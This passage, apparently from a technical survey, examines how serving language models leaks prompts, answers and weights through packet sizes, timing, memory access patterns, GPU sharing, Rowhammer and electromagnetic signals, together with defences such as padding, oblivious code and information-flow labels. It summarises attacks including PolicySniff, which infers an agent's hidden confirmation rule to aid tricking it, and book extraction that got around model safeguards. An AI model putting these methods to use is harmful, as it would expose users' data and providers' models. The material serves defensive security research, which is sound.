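| Random padding | 5 to 8 times the bytes of token text | 4–27% | 92.9% |
| Fixed-size packets | 230 times the bytes of token text | 2–3% | Not tested |
| Bundling | Text appears in later, larger pieces | 9–52% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | 2 to 3 times the traffic | Not tested | 93.3% |

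Cloudflare adopted random padding in 2024, after Weiss and colleagues proposed it. OpenAI followed in August 2025 and Microsoft in October, after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. Mistral and xAI also deployed fixes, but some providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think Microsoft's padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though a score of 92.9% is still high.

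Random padding weakens the signal without removing it. Suppose a token at a certain place in Bob's reply has either 5 or 7 characters, and the server adds 0 to 48 bytes, each amount equally likely. The padded token takes 5 to 53 bytes in the first case and 7 to 55 in the second. Only sizes of 5, 6, 54 and 55 settle the question, and the chance of seeing one is 2 in 49, or about 4%. If the observer sees *n* similar replies with fresh padding each time, the chance that at least one settles it is

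1 − (47/49)^*n*

This is 34% after 10 replies, 88% after 50 and 98% after 100. Doubling the padding roughly doubles the number of replies the observer needs. If the server chose the padding from a distribution without sharp limits, the average size would still differ by two bytes. The random error in an average of *n* replies shrinks as 1/√*n*, so with the same spread as here, about 14 bytes, it falls to one byte after 200 replies. The observer can get such repeats from an application that often opens with the same sentences, and can compare many places at once in a long reply.

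Fixed-size packets avoid this problem, with less overhead than Wei and colleagues' factor of 230 suggests. That figure, for padding to 1,024 bytes, counts only the text of the tokens, and real packets already carry much more. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found about 264 bytes of fixed data for each token in DeepSeek's API. A packet of that kind would grow only about fivefold.

Bundling was common before anyone presented it as a defence. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that Alibaba's models sent about 4 tokens at a time, while Claude 3 Haiku sent about 6 and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. Their classifier still scored 91.2% on the Claude model and 83.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In simulations, bundles of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but GPT-4o mini, the model in the table, was an exception they could not explain. Wei and colleagues had to combine 20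 processing steps to get the results in the table, and combining that many makes the text appear in visible jumps.

### The last connection

An application can undo the protection its model provider adds to replies. The application's server receives padded or bundled messages from the provider's API, unpacks them and often forwards the tokens to the user one at a time. In IFC terms, the connection to the user is another exit, and padding on the API connection does not protect it.

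Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by trying to identify the topic of a medical conversation from ten possibilities. They succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-4o's API, which bundled about two tokens at a time, but 92% of the time on a chatbot built on top of it. They also reached 92% on a chatbot behind a padded vLLM server. From the traffic of such applications, they then recovered an average of about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. The conditions favoured the attacker, who could collect thousands of sample conversations from the same application, with prompts built from structured records. They surveyed seven kinds of service and considered only one fully defended, the providers' own websites for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These websites combine bundling with padding to packets of several thousand bytes.

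### Sending on a schedule

Padding does not hide the gaps between packets. To hide them, Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. The empty messages must be the same size as the real ones, or the observer can ignore them. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds adds negligible delay but increases traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds increases traffic by less than 10% and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor McDonald and Bar Or describe a provider that sends tokens at fixed intervals in this way.

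If all packets have the same size and follow a schedule that starts when the request arrives, the observer's view depends only on the number of packets. With up to 1,000 packets per reply, this reveals at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A server could lower this limit by adding dummy packets until the total is a power of two from 1 to 1,024. That leaves 11 possible totals, which reveal at most 3.5 bits per reply. The padding would less than double the traffic, and it would not delay Bob's answer because the dummy packets come after it.

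## Can branches and memory accesses in inference code reveal secrets?

A fixed sending schedule hides the model's timing from the network but not from the machine's operator. The operator controls the operating system, which manages memory, and so can see which parts of memory a program uses even when an enclave keeps their contents unreadable. Another program on the same processor may be able to time some of the model's steps. Either observer learns something about a secret whenever it determines which branch the program takes, which address it reads or how long an instruction runs. The branch is the implicit flow from the WebTax example, except that here the program can leak the secret without assigning anything.

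Operating systems manage memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. To detect access to a page, the operator makes it temporarily unavailable. When the enclave next tries to use it, the processor reports a page fault, and the operator notes the access and restores the page. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer method on SGX, Intel's enclave for single applications. A tool called SGX-Step interrupts the enclave after every instruction, so the operator can count the instructions the enclave runs on each page. Intel leaves it to developers to ensure that these patterns don't reveal secrets.

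### One function, compiled two ways

A neural network passes the sums in most layers through an activation function. One of the simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A programmer can write it with a branch:

    if x < 0 then y := 0 else y := x

An observer who can tell the two paths apart learns the sign of *x*, which depends on both the input and the weights. For four-bit whole numbers, the same function without a branch is:

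    s := four copies of the sign bit of x
    y := x AND (NOT s)

If *x* is 3, its bits are 0011 and the sign bit is 0, so NOT *s* is 1111 and *y* is 0011. If *x* is −2, its bits are 1110 and the sign bit is 1, so NOT *s* is 0000 and *y* is 0000. Both runs execute the same instructions in the same order.

Compiler settings can determine whether the same source code leaks secrets. Spielman and colleagues compiled the ReLU function from TensorFlow's library for small devices with two settings of one compiler. With optimisation off, the compiler produced a conditional jump, and a difference of one instruction revealed the input's sign. With the default setting, it produced a conditional move, which selects a value without jumping. They consider the safe result an accident, since nobody chose the default for security.

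### The largest number in a window

Image-recognition networks often use max pooling, which slides a small window over a table of numbers and keeps the largest number at each position. In 2022, the widely used framework PyTorch did this on ordinary processors by scanning the window and updating a running maximum whenever it found a larger number. A window holding 1, 2, 3 in that order needs three updates, while 3, 2, 1 needs only one, so the running time depends on the image.

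Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, timed a small network on pictures from ten classes. On an Intel Xeon machine, median times distinguished 43 of the 45 pairs of classes. A classifier they trained on timing alone named the correct class 99.35% of the time. But each example it classified combined 100 images of the same class, each timed 500 times, so one answer took 50,000 runs, timed inside the program. The result does not show that an attacker could recognise one customer's photograph from one request.

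The second experiment was a form of membership inference on a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. A timing classifier for the original model was right 99.25% of the time. After the model was also trained on the 1,000 test images, the classifier's accuracy on them fell to 82.32%. Shukla and colleagues conclude that timing can reveal membership despite differential privacy.

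This doesn't show that the privacy guarantee failed. Further training on any images could have shifted the timings, and the paper reports no comparison with a model trained on different ones. The guarantee also covers timings, since they depend on the training data only through the weights, but it is much weaker for a group of 1,000 records than for one.

Their repair puts the current number and the running maximum in a two-entry table and uses the result of comparing them to choose which entry to read, so every window takes the same number of updates. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 99.35% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged in February 2022 that the issue was valid.

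### Finding weights at a threshold

Spielman and colleagues tried to extract the model's weights. In their main test, each neuron in the first layer applied the exponential function to its sum. SGX's mathematical library returns early when the result would be too large to store, which happens when the sum exceeds about 88.72168. The early return takes only 17 instructions, so the operator can see when a sum crosses the threshold.

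Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by one secret weight. The attacker raises and lowers the input, halving the range each time, until it finds the crossing point. If that is 3.2164, the weight is 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. A neuron with several inputs *i*, weights *w* and a bias *b* gives an equation at each crossing:

*i*₁*w*₁ + *i*₂*w*₂ + … + *b* = 88.72168

With 11 inputs, the attacker must solve for 11 weights and a bias, which takes 12 equations. Some must come from a different threshold, such as the one where the result becomes too small to store. If they all came from the same threshold, weights of zero and a bias of 88.72168 would satisfy every equation.

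The target was a network that predicts insurance costs, with 100 neurons and 1,200 secret numbers in its first layer. The attacker did not need to see the network's answers. Twenty search steps per number, or about 24,000 queries, brought the average error below 1%, although the worst error was about 450%. With 30 steps per number, the average error was 0.04% and the worst was 15%.

Deeper layers were harder to attack because their inputs come from other neurons. A common activation function, the sigmoid, outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, which are often too small to push a later neuron across a threshold. In a second network that used sigmoids, the attack recovered the first layer but not the second, because it could not determine the signs. A chatbot's customer, who can choose only tokens from a fixed list and not arbitrary numbers, would have even less control. Spielman and colleagues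 leave transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to future work.

A survey of popular frameworks suggests that the underlying weakness is common. PyTorch's sigmoid used a leaky exponential function from the system's standard library. Its softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only if the processor reported support for AVX, a set of instructions that handle several numbers at once. An SGX enclave typically has to get this information from the untrusted operating system, so the operator could falsely report that AVX is missing and make the program use the leaky version.

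### Timing an idle accelerator

Making both paths equally long does not prevent a leak if they leave the processor in different states. Recent Intel server processors contain AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices, which powers down in stages when idle. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that a multiplication that takes 50 clock cycles on a recently used unit takes up to 20,000 after a long pause. A program that shares a processor core with the model can time its own AMX multiplication, and a fast result means that the model has used AMX recently.

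Some models save time by stopping at an intermediate layer when confidence in the prediction is already high. Kalyanapu and colleagues built an image network that took essentially the same time whether it stopped early or ran to the end. Their attack still identified which path the network took in 99.72% of trials, by detecting the state that path left AMX in.

Early stopping can reveal whether an example was in the training data because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. On a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12, an attack identified 78% of training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of others. If only one candidate in 100 were a training example, fewer than 5% of the flagged candidates would be training examples.

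GATEBLEED could also reveal which of two experts a model had used, with 100% accuracy, but only when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. With a difference of four layers the accuracy was 82%, and with two it was 46%, no better than guessing. The experts in Mixtral are all the same size, so the 100% result is little evidence that the attack would work on models like it.

Keeping AMX permanently ready removes the signal but raises power use by up to 12%. Keeping it in its lowest power state uses no extra power but slows programs by 35%. The operating system can instead reset the unit whenever the core switches to another program. Below ten switches a second, this raises power use and slows programs by less than 2% each, but at 1,000 switches a second it raises power use by 11.6% and slows programs by 30%. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most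 serious variants.

### A taint rule for running time

Taint tracking can address all these leaks with one rule. An engineer labels the prompt and the weights as secret, and no value that carries or inherits that label may reach:

- the condition of a branch or the limit of a loop
- a memory address
- an instruction whose running time depends on the numbers it handles.

*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) defines an oblivious computation by the first two restrictions. Constant-time code must also meet the third. For example, some processors take longer to operate on floating-point numbers extremely close to zero.

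To see why the rule works, compare two runs that differ only in their secrets. Both start at the same instruction. If no secret can affect the next branch, address or duration, both runs reach the same next instruction at the same moment, and the argument repeats at each step. The observer's view is therefore the same list in both runs:

*view* = (instruction₁, address₁, time₁), (instruction₂, address₂, time₂), …

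This is the timing-sensitive noninterference described earlier. It also covers GATEBLEED, because both runs use AMX at the same times and leave it in the same state. Like any such proof, it holds only if the processor behaves as the engineer assumed.

The ReLU with a branch breaks the rule, and the version with a mask satisfies it. The PyTorch repair removes the branch but still breaks the rule, because the result of comparing secret values now determines which address is read. The two table entries usually lie in the same 64-byte line of the processor's cache, in which case an observer who sees only lines or pages learns nothing. A strict checker would still reject the code, but a programmer could fix this by selecting the larger number with a mask.

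Text generation breaks the rule too, because the loop stops when the model produces an end marker, and when that happens depends on the prompt and the weights. The engineer has to either run every answer to the maximum length or declassify the number of tokens.

A static checker can enforce the rule much as the Batch Isolation Checker does for customers' data, but it has to inspect branches and addresses as well as outputs. A dynamic checker can work on the compiled program, so it examines the instructions the processor executes, but only on the paths that the test inputs take.

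### What the compiler puts back

A source-code checker can approve a program that the compiler then makes unsafe. *Breaking Bad* (2024) examined cryptographic code whose programmers had deliberately avoided secret-dependent operations, and found that compilers had reintroduced some of them. The compilers replaced mask arithmetic with branches, added shortcuts that skip unnecessary arithmetic, and split one complicated condition into several branches. Both major open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM, did this, though GCC did it less often. A compiler might also turn the ReLU mask above back into a jump.

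Qu and colleagues do not claim that their program stays oblivious after compiler optimisation. An engineer who wants that assurance has to check the compiled program, and check it again whenever the compiler or its settings change.

GPU code is harder to check because much of it is closed. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, only in compiled form. A customer or model owner can analyse the machine code or time it with different inputs, but can't follow labels through the source. Ordinary matrix multiplication is less of a concern, because it reads every weight in an order that depends only on the matrices' sizes.

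### Hiding a table lookup

The steps before and after the matrix arithmetic are more prone to leaks. The tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens, usually runs on the main processor and looks up pieces of the prompt in tables. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how these lookups reveal the text. To process "_BPE", where "_" stands for a space, a common type of tokenizer first looks up the pairs "_" + "B", "B" + "P" and "P" + "E". If "_B" appears in the next round of lookups, the tokenizer must have joined the first pair. The table entries keep the same addresses while the service runs, so an operator who has worked out which address holds which entry can retrace the whole process and recover the text.

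An attack called TDXRay reconstructed prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, which extends enclave protection from a single application to a whole virtual machine. Lee and colleagues report that the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

The simplest oblivious lookup reads the whole table every time and uses masks to keep only the entry it needs, which is slow for tables with hundreds of thousands of entries. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which entry is needed with fewer reads. One version, square-root ORAM, stores the entries in a secret random order and reads each position at most once between reshuffles. It keeps recently read entries in a small store, which it searches in full on every lookup. If the needed entry is already there, it reads an unused dummy position instead, so the observer sees one new, random-looking position either way. A table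 of 10,000 entries needs reshuffling after every 100 lookups, because by then the dummies may have run out.

Reshuffling causes most of the slowdown. In tests with the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, square-root ORAM took 3.6 times as long as unprotected lookups without the reshuffles and 114.1 times as long with them. An ORAM that arranges the table as a tree took 19.3 times as long and roughly tripled the time to first token. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the operator can't watch its memory, made it more than 600 times slower because GPUs handle its many branches poorly.

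OTRO avoids most of the delay because the tables never change. It keeps several copies of them, each in a different secret order, and reshuffles used copies in the background while others serve lookups. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can process one while the tokenizer prepares the next. On an H100 with realistic prompt lengths, three of the four models tested produced their first token as quickly as they did without protection.

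Lee and colleagues prove that if two prompts need the same number of lookups, no observer with realistic computing power can tell their memory access patterns apart. Unlike strict noninterference, this guarantee depends on the strength of the secret shuffling. OTRO adds dummy lookups to round up the total, but an observer can still see the prompt's length in bytes. The proof does not cover instruction timing, and one comparison still uses a branch that depends on the data.

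The rest of the tokenizer isn't oblivious either. Its working memory can reveal each word's length and number of tokens. The prompt's total length doesn't show where the words divide, although Lee and colleagues regard both details as already known from it. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed sentences from token lengths in network traffic, so this remaining leak may matter more than OTRO's analysis suggests.

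### Models that skip work on purpose

Some models run faster because their memory accesses depend on secret data. In a typical layer, many neurons output zero, and a server can save time by not reading the weights that would multiply those zeros. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked PowerInfer, a serving engine that does this, on the processor of a TDX-protected machine. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the relevant weights for one neuron fill two 4-kilobyte pages, so a page fault shows exactly which neuron was active.

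The attacker can identify tokens by watching relatively few neurons. Telling 32,000 possible tokens apart takes at least 15 yes-or-no observations, and Jo and colleagues watched 100 neurons in the first layer, chosen to be as informative as possible in combination. To recover each token, they ran candidates through a copy of the model, starting with the most likely, until one activated the same neurons.

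On all five models tested, the recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap on which identical texts score 1. Watching the neurons slowed inference by only 3.7% to 7.2%. The operator needs the base model's weights to carry out the attack. A private adaptation of the model doesn't prevent it, though it raised the number of neurons the operator had to watch to 400.

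The direct defence is to do all the work and discard the results the model doesn't need. The table shows the overhead of doing this for three common shortcuts. The first figure is from Kalyanapu and colleagues, the second follows from the layer counts, and the third follows from a 32% saving that Jo and colleagues cite for a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

| Shortcut | What the pattern depends on | Computation without the shortcut |
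|---|---|---|
| Using 2 of 16 experts | The router's choice for each token | Up to 8 times as much |
| Stopping after 12 of 24 layers | The model's confidence | About twice as much for inputs that stop early |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Which neurons each token activates | About 1.5 times as much |

For a mixture-of-experts model, this removes the reason for having separate experts. An approach that needs less computation is to skip some of the work while hiding which parts are skipped. TENNOR does this for training networks whose last layer has up to hundreds of thousands of neurons. It groups similar neurons in a table and uses oblivious lookups to find the useful ones for each input. Inside TDX, it trained 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on a general-purpose ORAM, and cut one run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. These figures compare it with another protected system,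 so they don't show how much slower TENNOR is than ordinary sparse training. In hosted inference, the lookups would also have to fit into the time between tokens, which Lee and colleagues put at tens of milliseconds.

A provider could instead run the model on a GPU with its own enclave. Lee and colleagues assume that the operator cannot observe accesses to memory inside the GPU's package. If that holds, page faults on the main processor no longer reveal which experts or neurons the model used, and the provider can still save computation by using only some of them.

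## Can another program on the same GPU, or a sensor near it, read the model?

The labels described so far exist inside a program or a tool that analyses one, and the GPU does not track them. It may leave one program's data where the next can read it, or make one program wait while another runs. Heavy use of one part of its memory can corrupt the part beside it, and the chip radiates a weak signal that depends on the numbers it processes.

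A chatbot's ordinary customers can't carry out these attacks, because they can only send prompts. The attacker has to run its own code on the same GPU or a connected one, gain access to the machine's memory or wiring, or put a sensor near the chip. An attacker may be able to run code on the same GPU if the provider rents out shares of it to different companies.

### What the last program left behind

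GPUs have a small, fast scratch area called local memory. In 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf showed with an attack called LeftoverLocals that some GPUs did not clear this area between programs. A program could reserve local memory and, without writing to it, copy out its contents to recover the answers another user was getting from a language model. Lin, Yan and colleagues note in *GPUBreach* (2026) that older attacks had recovered web pages from data left in GPU memory.

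The remedy is to overwrite memory before another tenant can use it. Clearing the scratch area takes almost no time, and a GPU can fill its main memory with zeros in a fraction of a second. Reloading the weights takes longer, and the provider has to do it at every turn if tenants take turns and nothing may remain in memory between them. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that weights loaded at up to 6 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 2.7 seconds to load. This delay is negligible if tenants change once a day, but would take up much of the GPU's time if they changed every few seconds.

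### Timing a neighbour

Clearing memory doesn't protect against programs that run at the same time. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) attacked an AI agent whose hidden instructions contained one of two known rules, either to ask the user before a consequential action or to go ahead without asking. Knowing which agents don't ask would help someone planning to trick an agent into deleting files.

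The agent ran on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, in software that handles each selected expert as a separate job. The rule influences which experts later tokens use, which changes how long the work takes. The attacker's program repeatedly ran a tiny job and recorded when it had to wait. The attack identified the rule 94.17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both kinds of error are equally common, the attack reveals about 0.68 bits of a one-bit secret. Even on tasks where both rules led to the same decision, it was right 88.82% of the time.

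The test conditions favored the attacker, which knew both candidate rules, the task and the order of the requests, and had timed both rules on the same GPU beforehand. No third program was running. The attacker's probing raised the agent's median processing time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator ought to notice. Gentler probing, which slowed the agent by about half, reduced the attack's accuracy to 62.5%. vLLM may not leak in this way, since it issued the same sequence of GPU jobs at every decode step that Fu and colleagues examined. However, their attack timed prefill, and they did not try it on vLLM.

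PolicySniff reveals nothing about the weights, but earlier work used the same timing method, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, to recover the architecture of a neural network run by another program on the same GPU, with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 94.4%.

Programs on different GPUs can still delay each other's traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used these delays to tell 18 applications apart, ten of them neural networks. On rented machines, the F1 score was 96.8% when the victim used two GPUs and 73.4% when it used eight. The networks were small by current standards and were being trained, not serving requests. The rented machines used V100 GPUs, from the generation before the A100.

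The researchers then divided one rented machine into two virtual machines, each with its own GPUs. A spy program in one read NVIDIA's traffic counters to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the other was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6%. A tenant can switch on these counters by installing an older driver. The researchers did not try to identify neural networks across virtual machines.

A program that deliberately sends data could leak more over the same link. The fastest covert channel in the NVBleed tests carried about 70,600 bits per second, with 4.8% of them wrong. At that rate, if errors are ignored, a tampered program with access to 16 gigabytes of weights could send them to an accomplice in 21 days.

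### Partitions and private GPUs

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions with separate processors and memory. It stopped the PolicySniff attack, whose timing program detected no activity when run in the neighbouring partition. But partitions can still share parts of the GPU that are often overlooked.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU and a main processor, share one pool of counters and one driver. The counters track how often the GPU reads each region of the main processor's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. A spy in one partition can therefore trigger moves of its own data and time them. Using these timings, a classifier identified which of 20 language models another partition was running with about 94% accuracy. A classifier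 trained on one cloud's machine was right 72% of the time on another's.

That second test relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which a service that loads its model once would seldom show. The spy also estimated the number of tokens in a request to within 4.6 on average, but only for a model of 1 billion parameters that handled one request at a time. NVIDIA replied that it did not consider the finding a security issue, because the leak is coarse. That seems right for model theft, since the counters carried 8,500 bits per second when used as a covert channel, and 16 gigabytes would take almost six months to send at that rate.

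Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the shared counters and processors, but it is expensive for small models. A customer whose model fits in a 10-gigabyte partition of an 80-gigabyte A100 would occupy eight times the memory it needs. The owner of a large model loses little, since such models usually fill entire machines anyway, as Jain and colleagues point out. Information can still leak through the links between private GPUs, as NVBleed showed. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes another channel, through the main memory that separate GPUs share.

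### One flipped bit

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. If a program reads one row rapidly enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This is called Rowhammer, and GPUBreach uses it to access all of a GPU's memory.

The attacker targets the page table, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. NVIDIA's GPUs keep this table in the same memory as the programs' data. The attacker gets part of its own table placed on a row with a weak cell, then hammers the rows on either side until a bit flips in one entry. If the entry pointed to page 5 (0101 in binary), it might now point to page 7 (0111). Once the attacker finds that page 7 is one of its own, it frees the page and gets the driver to put another piece of its table there. The attacker can then use the corrupted entry to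 rewrite its own translations, which lets it read or change any other program's memory.

Lin and colleagues used this to copy the weights of running language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from four families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. Copying about 16 gigabytes took a minute and a half. They then compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros, with those of the public models. Fine-tuned versions scored at least 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to their own family, and the closest wrong match scored 0.94.

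This attack comes much closer to theft than the timing attacks, because the attacker held all the bytes. Lin and colleagues used them to identify the model's family, but left rebuilding a working model to future research. If a model were spread over many GPUs, an attacker would also have to succeed on every one.

The attacker must be able to run code on the victim's GPU, and the GPU's error correction must be off. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the complete attack only on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, but they found two cloud providers renting out A6000 or similar cards with error correction off by default. Large data-centre GPUs use a different kind of memory, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer at the time.

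Clearing memory promptly is a weak defence here. In another test, the attack captured a cryptographic key in 44 of 1,000 runs, even though the key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues also used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take full control of the host computer from the GPU. An attacker with that control can switch off any software that enforces labels.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. On these cards it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025). ECC blocks GPUBreach, but three flips in a group can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit.

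Lin and Qu (2026), in *GPUThor*, hammer some memory rows harder than others and get at least 500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks, including double and triple flips that ECC can't correct. They conclude that taking over a GPU is now practical even with ECC on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that the attack forced an ECC-protected A6000 to reset about every two hours. ECC no longer rules out the attack, but it is still worth using because it makes flips that are useful to an attacker much rarer.

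### Listening to the chip

When a number in a chip's register changes, the bits that flip draw current, and that current gives off an electromagnetic signal. Suppose a register starts at zero and receives the product of an input and a secret weight, which is either 2 or 3. For inputs of 3 and 5, a weight of 2 gives 6 and 10 (0110 and 1010), which each flip two bits. A weight of 3 gives 9 and 15 (1001 and 1111), which flip two and four bits. If the signal is stronger for an input of 5 than for an input of 3, the weight is probably 3. Real signals are noisy, so an attacker records them for many inputs and picks the weight whose expected bit flips best match the recordings.

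In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network by holding a probe against the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer for small devices. They chose inputs that were mostly zero so that each result depended on one weight. Recovering a weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings.

Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. From a metre away, through glass, they could test guesses at single weights. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth out of 5,106 candidates in three parts of the first layer. But they assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights next to each target. Without those, the attacker might have to try up to 18 trillion combinations for each weight,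 and would have to hold the other inputs steady, which a language model's fixed token values don't allow. They say the long-distance attack is not yet practical.

Metal shielding would stop the signal at a distance, but it does little against someone who can open the machine. To protect against that attacker, the engineer has to disguise the computation itself, for example by shuffling the order of the multiplications.

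### Scrambling the memory

A thief who has copied a GPU's memory still has to put the model's pieces in order. Ordinary serving software makes this easy, because it loads the layers in sequence into long unbroken stretches of memory. Working from such a copy, Jain and colleagues joined neighbouring pages and tried them in different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours.

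Their defence, CloakLM, loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights over memory in 2-megabyte pages. It can reshuffle the pages while the model runs, and it fills the connection between processor and GPU with dummy traffic to slow down copying. The same method had not succeeded against CloakLM after eight hours, even on 64 megabytes. That is only 32 pages, but they can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) orders.

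Each scrambling shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and shuffling once every 1,500 processing steps left overall performance unchanged. The dummy traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, while the time to copy 48 gigabytes rises from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and how much work the theft takes depends on the thief's method. The thief they considered tried complete orderings of the pages. If the secret model is an adaptation of a public one, a thief could instead compare each page with the public weights and place the pages one by one. GPUBreach found a close match between fine-tuned models and their base models, which suggests that this might work. CloakLM also excludes attackers who can read the page table, which GPUBreach lets an attacker do.

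### A label on every wire

The shared counters in PAGE404 are part of the chip's design, so software can't separate them completely. An engineer can look for such sharing before the chip exists. Hardware information-flow tracking gives every signal in the circuit a second bit, its label, which is 1 if a secret may have influenced the signal. Each logic gate gets a small companion circuit that computes the output's label. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b*, whose labels are *L*ₐ and *L*_b, the rule is

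*L*_out = (*L*ₐ AND *L*_b) OR (*L*ₐ AND *b*) OR (*L*_b AND *a*)

If an AND gate has a secret input *a* and a public input *b*, the label of its output (1 for secret, 0 for public) equals *b*. When *b* is 0, the output is 0 whatever *a* is, so it reveals nothing about *a* and its label is 0. When *b* is 1, the output equals *a*, so its label is 1. Simply joining the two input labels would mark the output secret in both cases. Tiwari and colleagues introduced this gate-by-gate method in 2009.

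It also covers timing, as long as the timing comes from the circuit's logic. If a multiplier finishes sooner for some secrets, its "done" wire changes in an earlier clock cycle, and that wire has a label like any other. In a design like the GH200's, an engineer could label one partition's memory requests and check whether the label ever reaches the signal that starts another partition's data moves. The shared counters should fail that check. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each partition its own group of counters, which would use more of the chip or leave each partition with fewer counters. The shared driver would need a separate software fix.

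Engineers mostly use the labels at design time, because building them into the chip would make it several times larger. The rule above, as written, needs five gates to track one. Engineers can instead use the labels in a simulation, where they add only computing time, or in a formal proof, and the finished chip runs at full speed without them. Checking at design time also catches faults while engineers can still fix them, since nobody can rewire a chip after it is sold.

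The analysis needs the full circuit description, which a provider that buys its GPUs doesn't have. It also misses Rowhammer and radiation, because in that description a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it, and wires don't radiate.

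## Can labels follow training data and documents through a model that mixes them?

The AND-gate rule can drop a secret's label whenever the secret makes no difference to the output. This is rarely possible in a language model, because each token of an answer draws on all the tokens before it, and training adjusts the same weights for every document. Any answer may therefore depend on the whole prompt and all the training data, so a strict tracker has to give it the join of all their labels.

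Suppose Bob's assistant has two documents in its prompt. All staff may read the holiday calendar, but only Bob and Carol may read a memo about a possible merger. Bob asks when the office closes in December. The calendar alone contains the answer, yet under the strict rule only people who may read both documents may see it:

{all staff} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Bob, Carol}

The assistant can't post the closing date for everyone to see. Its answer also becomes part of the next prompt, so the rest of the conversation carries the same restriction. Training data creates the same problem on a larger scale. If a company trains a coding assistant on 50 repositories and no engineer is allowed to read all 50, nobody is allowed to read any of its suggestions.

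This build-up of restrictions is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured it in simulated systems of AI agents. The number of agents and the way tools were divided among them strongly affected how far labels spread, so better system design can reduce the problem, but not when a single prompt holds both documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that how to pass labels through a language model is an open problem, and that for now the only safe assumption is that the output carries every input's label.

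### How much training text comes back

Labels on training data matter mainly because models can repeat that data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. In the best runs for the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards on the Claude and GPT models but not on the other two. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of a book or less. They mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, so the results are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary document could be recovered.

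Users can also receive training text without trying to. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose training data is public, so they could search it for every output. The longest run of copied text averaged 25 to 32 tokens when they prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of a training document, and 13 to 18 when they used ordinary sentences that were not in the data. In three of the four combinations of model and data, the models copied about as much, or more, with no prompt or a single common word as they did with the training prefixes. Most of that text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. A patient's record that occurs once is less likely to appear in an output, but these averages can't rule it out.

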